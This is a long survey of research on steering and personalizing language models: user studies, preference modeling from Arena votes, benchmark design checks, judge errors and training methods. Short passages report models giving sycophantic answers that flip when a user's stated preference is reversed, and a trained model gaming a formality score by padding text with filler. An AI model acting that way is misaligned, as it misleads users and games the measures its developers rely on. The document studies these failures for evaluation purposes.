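For the language-model study, the researchers had each of five models rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone. These rewrites became the goals. Participants saw the original headline and the goal, and had five attempts to get the same model to turn the original into the goal. To stop participants from dictating the answer, the researchers banned them from using any word that appeared in the goal but not in the original.

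In total, 62 participants worked on 118 goals. Another 70 people gave 2,030 ratings. For each rating, they either scored from 1 to 4 how satisfied they would be with a result if they had wanted the goal, or judged whether the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first.

| Model | Average satisfaction | Very satisfied | Last attempt closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 17% | 40% |
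| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.59 | 21% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.54 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.48 | 17% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.48 | 19% | 42% |
| Overall | 2.54 | 18% | 47% |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models steer poorly, and they emphasize how few ratings were "very satisfied". The average rating is milder, at 2.54, about halfway between "somewhat unsatisfied" and "somewhat satisfied". The number of ratings suggests that they cover all five attempts, including the first. A real user would keep the best of the five and would probably be more satisfied than these ratings suggest.

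Participants had four chances to revise, but their last headline was closer to the goal than their first no more than about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model above 50%, but its standard error is 6 percentage points and each model had only about 24 goals, so this doesn't show that Claude was easier to steer. All five models are from 2024.

One participant's attempts suggest why revising didn't help. The original headline was about what the actor James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before, and the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's headline ended with "Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", which is quite close to the goal.

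The participant then tried to get "Sopranos" into the headline but could not use the word in the prompt, so the next prompt asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice. The result was a literal headline that began "High Notes of Heredity". Each later prompt repeated all the earlier instructions and added another, and the fifth headline no longer included the critical analysis.

This is partly a failure of steering and partly a result of the ban. Someone who wanted a reference to *The Sopranos* would normally type the name of the show. The ban adds a difficulty that users don't have, which makes the steerability gap look larger. On the other hand, participants could see exactly what they were aiming for, while many users work out what they want as they go. It isn't clear which matters more.

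### What the image study adds

The larger study covered ten image models, with 554 goal images and 18,550 ratings. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. In 62% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the goal image than the first, so revising helped somewhat more than it did with headlines.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from participants learning to steer rather than from having more tries. They gave GPT-4o a participant's first prompt and asked for variations, without showing it the goal or any of the images. With as many attempts as the participant had, the variations achieved 52% of the participant's improvement from first to best image, and with 20 variations the figure rose to 87%.

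Blind rewriting isn't quite the same as chance, because GPT-4o was asked for "more detailed" descriptions, and extra detail may help whatever the goal is. Even so, a test that gives people several attempts needs a comparison like this one, or some lucky results will count as steering.

The image study also has some evidence that the participants' wording was only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, raters thought a participant's first prompt described the goal better than it described the image the model had made from it. This would have been rare if the models had followed the prompts closely. The headline study has no equivalent measure, which makes its low scores harder to interpret.

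### Estimating tastes from votes

Fradkin and colleagues started from 128,317 votes cast in 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and choose between them. Unlike the participants who copied headlines, these voters judged answers to their own questions.

The researchers fitted a preference model to these votes. It gives each response a value, $V$, which depends on 13 features of style, such as length, tables, emoji and links. It also depends on an LLM judge's rating of the response's accuracy and on which model wrote it. If a user doesn't reject both responses, the probability of choosing response A over response B is

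$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The units are called logits.

Users differ in how much they value each feature of a response. For the average user, a table adds 0.16 logits, so they would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. But the standard deviation across users is 0.78. For someone one standard deviation below the average, a table subtracts 0.62 logits, which lowers the probability to 35%. By these estimates, 42% of users prefer responses without tables and 46% dislike emoji. Only 9% prefer shorter responses, so the user who wants short, warm answers is in a small minority.

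These are estimates of how tastes vary across the population. The researchers drew simulated users from the estimated distribution rather than working out the tastes of any actual voter.

### Simulated steering

For each of 100 simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest style tastes into as many as four plain instructions. One user's list asked for a short answer, no links, measured claims and no emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, then answered 100 Arena prompts once without instructions and once for each user. The preference model predicted how often people with particular tastes would choose the steered response over the unsteered one:

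| Tastes used for scoring | Average gain (logits) | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The intended user's | 1.1 | 68% |
| The average user's | −0.02 | 49% |
| A different user's | −0.01 | – |

The gain seems to depend on the match between the response and the user, because the average user would also have gained if the instructions had simply made the responses better. The result for a different user adds little evidence for this. The preference model adds up the value of each feature, so the average over many other users will always be close to the result for the average user.

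The gains also varied widely between responses. If every response had gained 1.1 logits, the win rate would have been 75%. It was 68% because some responses gained a lot and others little or nothing.

For all six models tested, steered responses beat the same model's unsteered ones 67% to 71% of the time. But how much a model gains from steering doesn't reliably show how good its steered responses are. Llama 4 Maverick's steered responses beat its own unsteered ones 69% of the time, but they beat Gemini's unsteered ones only 54% of the time. As with Model B, a user might still prefer something else even after getting most of what the model can offer.

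### Steering compared with choosing another model

A platform can also leave the prompt alone and route the request, which means giving the user a response from whichever model suits them. Fradkin and colleagues compared both approaches with always using unsteered Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same users and prompts:

| Approach | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten models' responses for the average user | 52% |
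| Pick the best of ten models' responses for this user | 65% |
| Steer Gemini for this user | 68% |
| Choose a model for this user, then steer it | 72% |
| Pick the best of six models' steered and unsteered responses for this user | 77% |

Most of the benefit of routing comes from knowing the user. In the researchers' larger set of 4,916 prompts, users were predicted to be happier with the responses chosen for them individually than with Gemini's, even though the chosen responses came from models with a lower average benchmark score (63, compared with 70 for Gemini).

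Routing needs ten responses for every one the user sees, while steering needs only one. Some of routing's advantage, like that of blind rewriting, comes from the extra tries. Picking the best of ten Gemini responses for each user produced about two-thirds as much gain as picking among ten different models.

These figures apply when the user's tastes are already known. When those tastes had to be learned from simulated choices between pairs of responses, steering Gemini achieved about a third of the full gain after 10 choices and 63% after 40. That is encouraging for regular users of a chatbot, if their tastes stay the same.

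### How much to trust a predicted win

No person saw any of the steered responses. The instructions and the scores both came from the same simulated tastes. The 68% therefore mainly shows that Gemini can follow simple style instructions and that, by the preference model's estimates, the features those instructions change matter to users. It doesn't show that people can describe their own tastes this accurately.

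The preference model may also miss some of the harm. The LLM judge that rated accuracy was instructed to ignore helpfulness, so a response that became too short to be useful could keep a perfect score.

A more specific weakness is that links account for 42% of the gain from steering Gemini, although only 4% of the responses in the Arena data contained one. The preference model gives a link the same value whether or not it works, and Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the links Gemini added may not work. If links were worth nothing, steering would win 61% of the time and routing 64%, which would still support some benefit from steering but not an advantage over routing.

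The assumption that tastes persist is harder to check. Single votes would look the same whether half of all users always like tables and the other half never do, or every user likes tables in half of their conversations, depending on their mood. A stored profile would help only in the first case. The preference model adjusts for the kind of prompt, which removes some of this variation but probably not all of it. Arena links few votes to the same person, and the researchers did not use those links.

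Three other studies provide some evidence on persistence:

- *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 people repeat their choices between chatbot responses after three days. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when their first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight.
- Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 frequent Arena voters. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by another. They see this as strong evidence that tastes differ, but with an average of 59 prompts per person and 20 models to rank, each model came up only about six times. Rankings based on so few votes would differ a lot even if everyone had the same tastes.
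- Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that the description still fitted.

What people say they want therefore seems quite stable, but their choices between two particular responses are less stable, so an instruction based on a few past choices could easily be wrong.

### When real users judge the result

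Kirk and colleagues also tested whether personalization worked for these 530 people. Each participant typed a prompt and chose among four responses without knowing which model wrote each one. One came from a generic Llama 3.1 model, and one from a Llama 3.1 model whose system prompt described the participant. The other two came from models the researchers had fine-tuned on people's ratings.

Participants chose the response from the model with the description less often than the generic response (17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0%). Random choice would give 25%. Much of the difference seems to be due to length. The model with the description wrote shorter first replies (262 characters on average, compared with 306), and participants tended to choose longer ones. After adjusting for length, the difference in choices was not significant.

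This doesn't directly contradict the 68% from Fradkin and colleagues, because the prompts were so different. Their prompts contained demographic information, and some added a summary of the participant's preferences and past conversations. Neither kind is much like "keep the answer short". A model given someone's age and job has to work out whether they matter to the question, and models tend to overestimate how much they do. When Zhang and colleagues asked which facts about a user should affect a response, annotators picked about 20% of them and language models picked 40% to 60%. An instruction about length or emoji applies to almost any response, so the model rarely has to judge whether it's relevant. The models were different too, and no study has tried both kinds of prompt on the same people.

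The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about simulated users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, and its choices reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

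Fradkin and colleagues used a different kind of simulation, a statistical model fitted to votes, and checked that it predicts held-out votes reasonably well. However, those votes were on ordinary responses, and a model can predict them well on average but still be wrong about how much a particular person would gain from steering.

### What each design can establish

| | Vafa and colleagues | Fradkin and colleagues |
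|---|---|---|
| Goal | One specific output | A simulated user's tastes in style |
| Who words the request | The participant | The researchers, who know the tastes exactly |
| Who judges the result | Other people | A preference model fitted to votes |
| Main source of doubt | Artificial goals and banned words | Predicted choices and stable tastes |

Only the reproduction task can show that people have trouble getting a model to do something it is able to do. The simulation writes the instructions for the user, which removes that difficulty, so it is better suited to estimating what a platform could gain from knowing what each user likes.

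The poor results from the first and the good results from the second are compatible, because thousands of different responses are short and free of emoji, while a participant copying a headline has to match one particular combination of words. Most everyday requests probably fall somewhere in between. The user writing to her father would accept many different messages, but she would reject many short ones without emoji.

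Neither design provides much evidence about the warmth she wants or about values. Headlines have little room for either. The preference model includes positive tone, but its estimate of how much users differ in their preference for it is close to zero and very imprecise. It has no feature for the values a response expresses. To measure warmth and values, researchers would need people to bring their own questions, describe what they want in their own words, and choose between steered and unsteered responses without knowing which is which. Repeating the choices a few weeks later would show whether the descriptions still worked.

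## Checking that a score reflects steerability

A model can score well on a steerability test without using the profile much. Suppose a judge choosing between a long answer and a short one picks the longer answer 90% of the time for a user who likes length, and 60% of the time for a user who likes brevity. Its accuracy is 90% for the first user and 40% for the second, which averages 65%, but the profile changes how often it picks the longer answer by only 30 percentage points.

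If $s$ is the share of test users who like length, and $p$ and $q$ are how often the judge picks the longer answer for each kind of user, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,p + (1-s)(1-q)$$

When the two kinds of user are equally common, accuracy is 50% plus half the change in the judge's choices, so either number can be calculated from the other. With any other mix, the judge's default preference affects the score too:

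| Judge | Half of users like length | 80% of users like length |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer answer 90% or 60% of the time, depending on the user | 65% | 80% |
| Picks the longer answer 90% of the time for everyone | 50% | 74% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 80% |

With the uneven mix of users, a judge that partly adapts to them scores no higher than one that always picks the longer answer. If 80% of real users prefer longer answers, the 80% score may be a fair estimate of how often they would agree with the judge. To measure steerability, an evaluator should report accuracy for each kind of user and give the groups equal weight.

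The mix of users can also change the apparent value of personalization. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on requests from users of a Chinese chatbot, with and without a short user profile. A reward model that also saw the profile preferred the personalized answers only 45.2% of the time. But about two-thirds of the test users rarely or never rated answers, and the personalized answers did worst for them. Weighting five groups of users equally raised the figure to 49.9%, and for one group it was 62.8%.

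### A baseline with no profile

Running the test again without the profile shows how well a model scores when it has no profile to follow. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which this baseline is about 50%, because each pair of answers appears with two criteria that favour opposite answers. For example, one essay about pineapple on pizza covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and the criterion determines which is better.

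The researchers compared this test with Preference Bench, an existing benchmark whose criteria rarely change which answer is better. The last column shows the models' scores on Preference Bench when they were told to give poor answers higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would score close to zero.

| Model | Reversing pairs, no criterion | Reversing pairs, with criterion | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion | Preference Bench, told to prefer poor answers |
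|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 30.8% |
| UltraRM 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 91.0% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.4% | 85.0% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores with a criterion are similar on the two tests, but the criterion accounts for 40 points of one and less than 1 point of the other. These models are old, and the comparison is mainly useful for what it shows about the tests. (The main test by Ma and colleagues withheld the profile altogether, so it couldn't measure any such gain.)

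The same check is useful for newer models. The reward model in *UXBench Pro* matched real users' choices 81.9% of the time when given their profiles, close to human annotators' 82.7%, though the annotators apparently didn't see the profiles. Without the profiles, the model scored 76.9%, so the profiles added only 5 points.

That gain was also uneven. The profile added 14 points on pairs where the better answer matched the user's preferred style, but nothing on pairs where the better answer reflected the user's current state or underlying need. The researchers also tested 18 LLM judges, and all of them improved on the style pairs. The overall score alone would not show where the profile helped.

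### Opposite profiles for the same answers

A model may beat the baseline without understanding the preference, by using something else in the profile, such as the subjects the user asks about. A better test is to reverse the preference and leave everything else unchanged.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that read a user's past choices. They swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" so that the same history described someone with opposite tastes. After the swap, 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Yet the models did use the histories, which had raised accuracy on one set of training data from about 48% to at least 97%.

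The models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, though, and were right on just 51% to 60% of new pairs. They had barely learned to personalize, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

Hong and colleagues reversed all seven parts of their user profiles, including age, schooling and experience with AI. This changed their reward model's accuracy by 7.3 points overall and 17.4 points on the style pairs. A placebo profile with no information changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, which helps rule out the possibility that any extra text in the prompt would have had the same effect.

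Some opposite profiles should go against what the model prefers by default, because a test with only reasonable alternatives can miss failures to steer. Llama 3 8B Instruct followed 85% of the criteria when both answers were reasonable, but when told to prefer poor answers, it still chose the good one 86.5% of the time.

A model sometimes reverses its answer when it shouldn't. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined questions on which models had given sycophantic answers. When the researchers reversed the user's stated preference, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite position. An opposite-profile test therefore needs some questions, such as factual ones, on which the answer should stay the same.

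*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gives another reason not to equate a change in score with steerability. Three reward models scored the same answers under different descriptions of the user. One gave its most favourable scores when the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, and another gave its least favourable. The paper goes too far in treating any change in score as a fault, since a warm answer may suit a distressed user better. But if a description raises or lowers the scores of all answers equally, the reward model's choices don't change. A more informative test is whether the description changes the gap in score between two answers to the same question.

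### The wrong-user control

Opposite profiles are hard to construct from a real person's history. A wrong-user control uses another person's preferences instead. Researchers can score a steered response by a different user's preferences. Fradkin and colleagues did this and found no gain for that user. Researchers can also give the model another user's profile and measure how far its accuracy falls.

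The second version can greatly exaggerate how much a model has learned about a person. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a system built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the category of a news article, using a history of the user's earlier articles. They then replaced the history in several ways:

| History given to the model | Accuracy | Points below the user's own history |
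|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similar in wording | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, removed only for the test | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

The 10-point fall with a random user's history overstates how personalized the model is, because a random user also writes about different subjects, and the wrong subjects lower its score. When the model was given only the category labels of the earlier articles, with no text, the gap between the user's own history and a random one was still 86% as large. For users who weren't in the training data, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.1 to 2.2.

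The table also has two versions of the no-profile baseline. When profiles are removed, a model trained to rely on them does worse than one trained without them, so removing them only for the test makes them look about twice as valuable as they are. Researchers who train a model to use profiles should compare it with one trained without them.

Replacing a user's history with a similar user's is a demanding control. A model that scores no better with the right user's history may still be using preferences, because similar users may share them. To test values, the best replacement would be a user who asks about the same subjects but holds different views. For a question about caring for elderly parents, that could be someone who often writes about family but puts independence first. *Less Is Personal* (2026) combines several such replacements with blind human judgments, and asks people separately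 whether a response did the task and whether it fitted the user's style.

Passing the wrong-user control isn't enough to show steerability either. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave LLM judges examples of one person's past judgments. For 20 of 21 people, the judges predicted new helpfulness judgments better with that person's examples than with other people's. But overall they were no more accurate than always guessing each person's most common verdict. The people called about 31% of comparisons neutral, while judges given no examples almost never did, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how often people say "neutral".

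### When a value and a style always go together

If every user with traditional values in a test also likes warm answers, a model that responds only to the preference for warmth will seem to follow traditional values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately paired values with styles and then separated them. The forum post *do llms learn our preferences or just our behaviors* is based on this NeurIPS 2025 paper.

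They used 11 values: six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and avoiding harm, and five of Schwartz's basic values. For the surface styles, they had GPT-4o suggest contrasts such as formal and informal address, and kept 20 that people rated as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. Each test then worked like this:

1. The prompt listed 5, 20 or 40 past choices between AI tools. The user always chose, say, the tool that avoided harm and was formal over the one that was just and informal.
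2. The last question swapped the styles, so the user had to choose between a tool that avoided harm but was informal and one that was just but formal.
3. The model predicted the user's choice. Picking the tool that avoided harm counted as following the value.

The nine models, from 2024 and 2025, followed the value at an average rate of 0.30, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving more examples made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 0.25, possibly because the models often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning.

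The past choices fit both predictions. People could tell which tool expressed which value, but Ashkinaze and colleagues don't report how people would answer the ambiguous question. More worryingly, telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 0.33. That instruction made clear which prediction was correct, although the models still had to work out what the value was.

The rate also varied between values, from well below 0.30 for some to 0.51 for tradition, so a benchmark about religion and family could make a model look better than one about fairness would. Whatever the values, an evaluator can avoid the problem by giving every value group the same mix of style preferences, as EVALUESTEER does.

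### Answer order and wording

A judge that always picks the first answer scores 100% if the correct answer always comes first. Putting the correct answer first in half the comparisons lowers this judge's score to 50%. Running every comparison in both orders does the same and also shows which verdicts depend on the order. In *UXBench Pro*, the reward model's average bias toward one position was small, but reversing the order still changed 9.3% of its verdicts, so the researchers averaged the results from both orders.

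The wording of the profile can matter much more. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), an LLM judge compared outputs on behalf of users described in the prompt. When one user's description was reworded, the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the outputs rose from 49.4% to 73.4%. The paper's win rates leave out ties and order-dependent verdicts, so only 119 comparisons counted toward this user's result after the rewording. A win rate calculated this way covers only the pairs where the judge consistently preferred one output, and it should be published with the number of comparisons left out.

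Five of the six main preference reversals in that paper persisted after the rewording, so a conclusion can hold even when verdicts are sensitive to wording. To check whether it does, an evaluator can write several versions of each profile that mean the same thing and report the range of scores. Running the original version twice shows how much of that range is due to chance.

### Writing an answer and choosing one

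Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tests choices between fixed answers rather than open-ended writing. *UXBench Pro* tests both, and its results for the two differ. As a judge, GPT-5.5 gained only 3 points on style pairs when given the profile, the smallest gain of any system tested. When it wrote answers itself, it was the only one of seven assistants whose answers improved with the profile for all five groups of users.

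This is partly because GPT-5.5 was already the best LLM judge on style without a profile, which left less room to improve. The other assistants tended to shorten their answers when given a profile, and those that shortened them most did worst. A forced-choice test can't reveal this kind of side effect, because the model chooses between answers it didn't write.

*PairPref* (2026) runs both kinds of test on the same pairs of situations, where a stored preference should affect the answer in one but not the other. To succeed at writing, a model must use the preference only where it applies and complete the request both times. The benchmark excludes answers that hedge by offering one option for each situation, since they would fit either way. Otherwise, a model could get credit for adapting without deciding whether the preference applies.

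### Errors from judges and synthetic answers

Free-form answers need a grader, often an LLM judge. If the judge makes random errors on 10% of two-way decisions, a true accuracy of 80% will appear as 74%, and a true change of 30 points between profiles will appear as 24 points. Random errors therefore make models look less steerable than they are. Consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers, can make an unsteerable model look steerable.

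*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell if a response made proper use of a user's history. When a response failed to follow a relevant preference, people recognized the error 94.4% of the time and the best judge 63.9%. The judges often noticed a problem but misidentified it, saying the response had used a preference that didn't apply. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly. If judges like these graded a steerability test, a model that ignored the profile it was given would get too much credit.

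The share of errors a judge catches means little without the share of good responses it wrongly rejects. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, a judge that accused every response of overusing the history would have caught 67.7% of the errors, but it would also have rejected every good response. Kimi K2.5 caught 66.5% of the errors and rejected 24.6% of the good responses, while Qwen3-32B caught 32% and rejected 2.5%.

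Using a second judge from another developer is a reasonable check for favouritism. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) had four judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, score the same responses from a Qwen model, and concluded that its findings weren't due to the original Qwen judge favouring its own family. But judges from different developers can share a preference, such as one for longer answers. Of these checks, only comparing a sample of verdicts with people's judgments would reveal a shared preference.

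Synthetic answers also cause errors, because a model told to write an answer with a particular flaw doesn't always do so. Liu and colleagues had people check 100 of the 403 scenarios in *PersEvalBench*, found that 12 of the supposedly flawed responses lacked the intended error, and corrected them. If the unchecked scenarios have the same error rate, about 36 of them are faulty, and a judge could lose points for judging those correctly.

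Synthetic labels can be unreliable too. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label which answers five invented users would prefer. When the same model later scored each answer separately for those users, its scores matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time, while those of Llama 3 70B Instruct matched them 79.6% of the time. No real users were asked, so the lower figure doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo is worse at judging what the users would prefer. Filtering can also add bias, as when Ghate and colleagues kept only items that GPT-4.1 answered correctly given the relevant profile entries.

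### Many comparisons from a few conversations

EVALUESTEER's 165,888 comparisons come from only 24 conversations, with 6,912 from each. A model tends to get comparisons from the same conversation right or wrong together, so treating them as independent makes the score look far more certain than it is.

The effective number of comparisons is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total, $m$ is the number per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same conversation. Even if $\rho$ were only 0.05, EVALUESTEER's 165,888 comparisons would be worth about 480 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on a score of 75% would then be about 4 points, compared with 0.2 if every comparison were independent.

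An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty without knowing $\rho$ by resampling whole conversations:

1. Draw 24 conversations at random from the 24 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score using every comparison from the conversations drawn, counting a conversation twice if it came up twice.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
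4. Sort the scores and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

A model might score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on four conversations, an average of 75%. Drawing four conversations with replacement could give the first one twice, plus the third and fourth, for an average of 77.5%. The averages of other draws would range from 60% to 90%, even if each conversation contained thousands of comparisons.

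To estimate how much a profile helps, the evaluator should score each resample of conversations with and without the profile and record the difference. Otherwise, differences in conversation difficulty will obscure the gain. EVALUESTEER reuses 18 value profiles, so a fuller analysis would resample those too. Neither step accounts for subjects the benchmark doesn't cover.

Resampling works badly with very few units. Romanova and colleagues resampled both users and training runs, but three runs can produce only ten combinations. For the 0.9-point advantage over matched articles, resampling gave an interval from 0.1 to 1.8. A standard calculation based on the three runs gave an interval from −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

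The *Deep Value Benchmark* has a milder version of the same problem. Its confidence intervals treat 104,725 answers as independent, although they come from only 400 combinations of values, styles and settings. In the worst case, if all the answers about each combination were the same, the margin of error on the 0.30 average would be about 0.045 instead of 0.003. The average would still be far below 0.50, but some of the smaller differences between models might no longer be statistically significant.

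### A checklist for reading a published score

- What does the model score on the same items with no profile, and do its choices reverse when the profile does?
- How many test users want each kind of answer, and what is the score for each group?
- Does the user's own profile do better than one from a similar user?
- Did the researchers vary values and styles independently?
- Did they try both answer orders and several wordings, and how many verdicts did they leave out?
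- Who decided which answers were correct, and how often do people agree with them?
- If the claim is about writing, did the model write anything?
- How many different conversations and users are there, and does the margin of error reflect those numbers?

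## Making models more steerable and measuring the gain

A method for making models more steerable should bring results closer to what the user asked for, change little else and not cost too much. Chang and colleagues provide the most detailed numbers on the first two criteria. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, through their text-rewriting test and tried better prompts, repeated attempts and further training.

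### Better prompts and repeated attempts

Some prompts added concrete advice to the basic request, such as joining short sentences or avoiding contractions. Others told the model to discuss possible edits before rewriting. The researchers tried several of these prompts with and without an instruction to change nothing else.

The basic prompt with the warning had a median miscalibration of 0.667. Removing the warning and adding advice lowered this to 0.444, so the changes were closer to the size requested. Orthogonality, which measures movement in unwanted directions, stayed high whatever the wording, although the warning reduced it somewhat. The warning seems to restrain all of the model's changes, including the ones the user wants.

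The advice was also more specific than most users would write, because it came from the model's own plans for editing the text. Simpler requests may not need such specific advice. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, plain instructions about length, links and emoji produced a clear predicted gain.

The second method, best-of-N sampling, generated several versions and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1 on a single attempt. Its median orthogonality was 0.673, also better than any larger model's on one attempt.

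The result shows that Llama-3.1-8B can write better versions than it usually does. It doesn't show that the small model is more steerable than GPT-4.1, because only the small model got extra attempts, and a program that knew the exact target chose among them.

Finding those versions takes more and more attempts. Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031. Going from four attempts to 128 takes five doublings, so it lowered the error by at most 0.155, to no lower than about 0.25.

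Best-of-N also needs a way to score every attribute the user cares about. If a user wants a short, warm answer, a program can count the words, but an LLM judge or a trained reward model would have to score the warmth. The user would then get the version that model scores as warmest, so the result depends on how accurate its scores are.

### Training a model to reduce its steering error

Chang and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to make good rewrites more common. They tested only reading difficulty and formality, and each training request was to change just one of them. For each request, the model wrote 64 versions. The researchers kept the eight closest to the target and the eight furthest from it, then trained the model to make the closer ones more likely.

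They tested the result on 1,024 requests based on 64 texts that were not in the training data. The table shows the average scores, and zero is the best value for each.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
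| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

(The paper's text gives the trained model's orthogonality as 0.121, but its table shows that this is the best-of-128 figure.)

The rows in this table can be compared fairly because they all use the same starting model, texts and targets. The figures for prompts and for best-of-four can't be compared with those in the table because they are medians for a harder test with four attributes.

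Training reduced the steering error by 60%, twice as much as best-of-128 did, but orthogonality rose slightly. The last two rows show why a developer should measure both kinds of error. Training the model only to avoid side effects almost eliminated them but left the texts further from the target than before training. That reward did not depend on how far a text had moved in the requested direction, so training did not teach the model to move it by the right amount.

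The untrained model's orthogonality is misleadingly low because the model copied the source text word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%). A copy has no side effects, but it also ignores the request. A model that copied every text would score a perfect 0 on orthogonality and 1 on miscalibration. The untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986, barely better than 1.

If the copies scored zero, the other 889 rewrites must have averaged about 0.169, slightly worse than the trained model's 0.160. Near-copies probably lowered the untrained model's score too. Its rewrites scored 0.864 against their sources on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The trained model's rewrites scored 0.529, and it never copied a text.

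Training therefore doesn't seem to have increased side effects relative to how much the model changes the text. But orthogonality doesn't measure the absolute size of unwanted changes, which are probably larger in the trained model's bigger rewrites.

One request was to make a text less formal. The untrained model copied the text, while the trained model turned "thrust into the limelight" into "totally getting roasted" and added many filler words. The formality score fell by 17.3 points, as requested. But the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6.

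The model learned to lower its formality score by adding filler. Adverbs and interjections, which reduce the score, rose from 4.4% of the words to 21.6%. Few people who asked for a less formal text would want so many. A model trained on a formula should therefore also be tested in another way, such as by having readers judge its output.

Chang and colleagues also tested the model on requests to change both attributes, which it hadn't seen in training. Before training, average orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.216 when both attributes had to rise or fall together and 0.330 when they had to move in opposite directions. After training, the averages were 0.322 and 0.317. Because the gap disappeared, the researchers think the model learned to control the two attributes separately. But the gap closed mainly because the score on the easier, same-direction requests got worse, while the score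 on the harder ones barely improved.

Whether training takes less compute than repeated attempts depends on how often people use the model. One pass through the 3,072 training requests takes about 197,000 rewrites, as many as best-of-128 would use on 1,536 requests, and updating the model takes additional compute. After that, each request needs only one rewrite. Training makes more sense for a busy service with a fixed set of attributes, and repeated attempts make more sense for occasional use or attributes that keep changing. The researchers trained only this 8-billion-parameter model, so the gain may differ for larger ones.

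### Steering a reward model with example preferences

Training for every user would be impractical. Hong and colleagues built a trained reward model that reads example preferences whenever it scores a response, so a developer can change its standards without retraining it. It compares two responses, A and B, like this:

1. The input starts with a set of examples. Each contains a prompt, the response that someone chose and the one they rejected, with no explanation of what the choices have in common.
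2. The new prompt and response A follow. The model produces two numbers: a utility, $u_A$, and an evidence score, $s_A$.
3. The model does the same for response B, with the same examples.
4. The difference between the utilities gives the probability that A is the preferred response, by the same formula that Fradkin and colleagues fitted to votes.

The evidence scores determine the model's uncertainty about that probability. A beta distribution represents this uncertainty, as in the benchmark by Miehling and colleagues.

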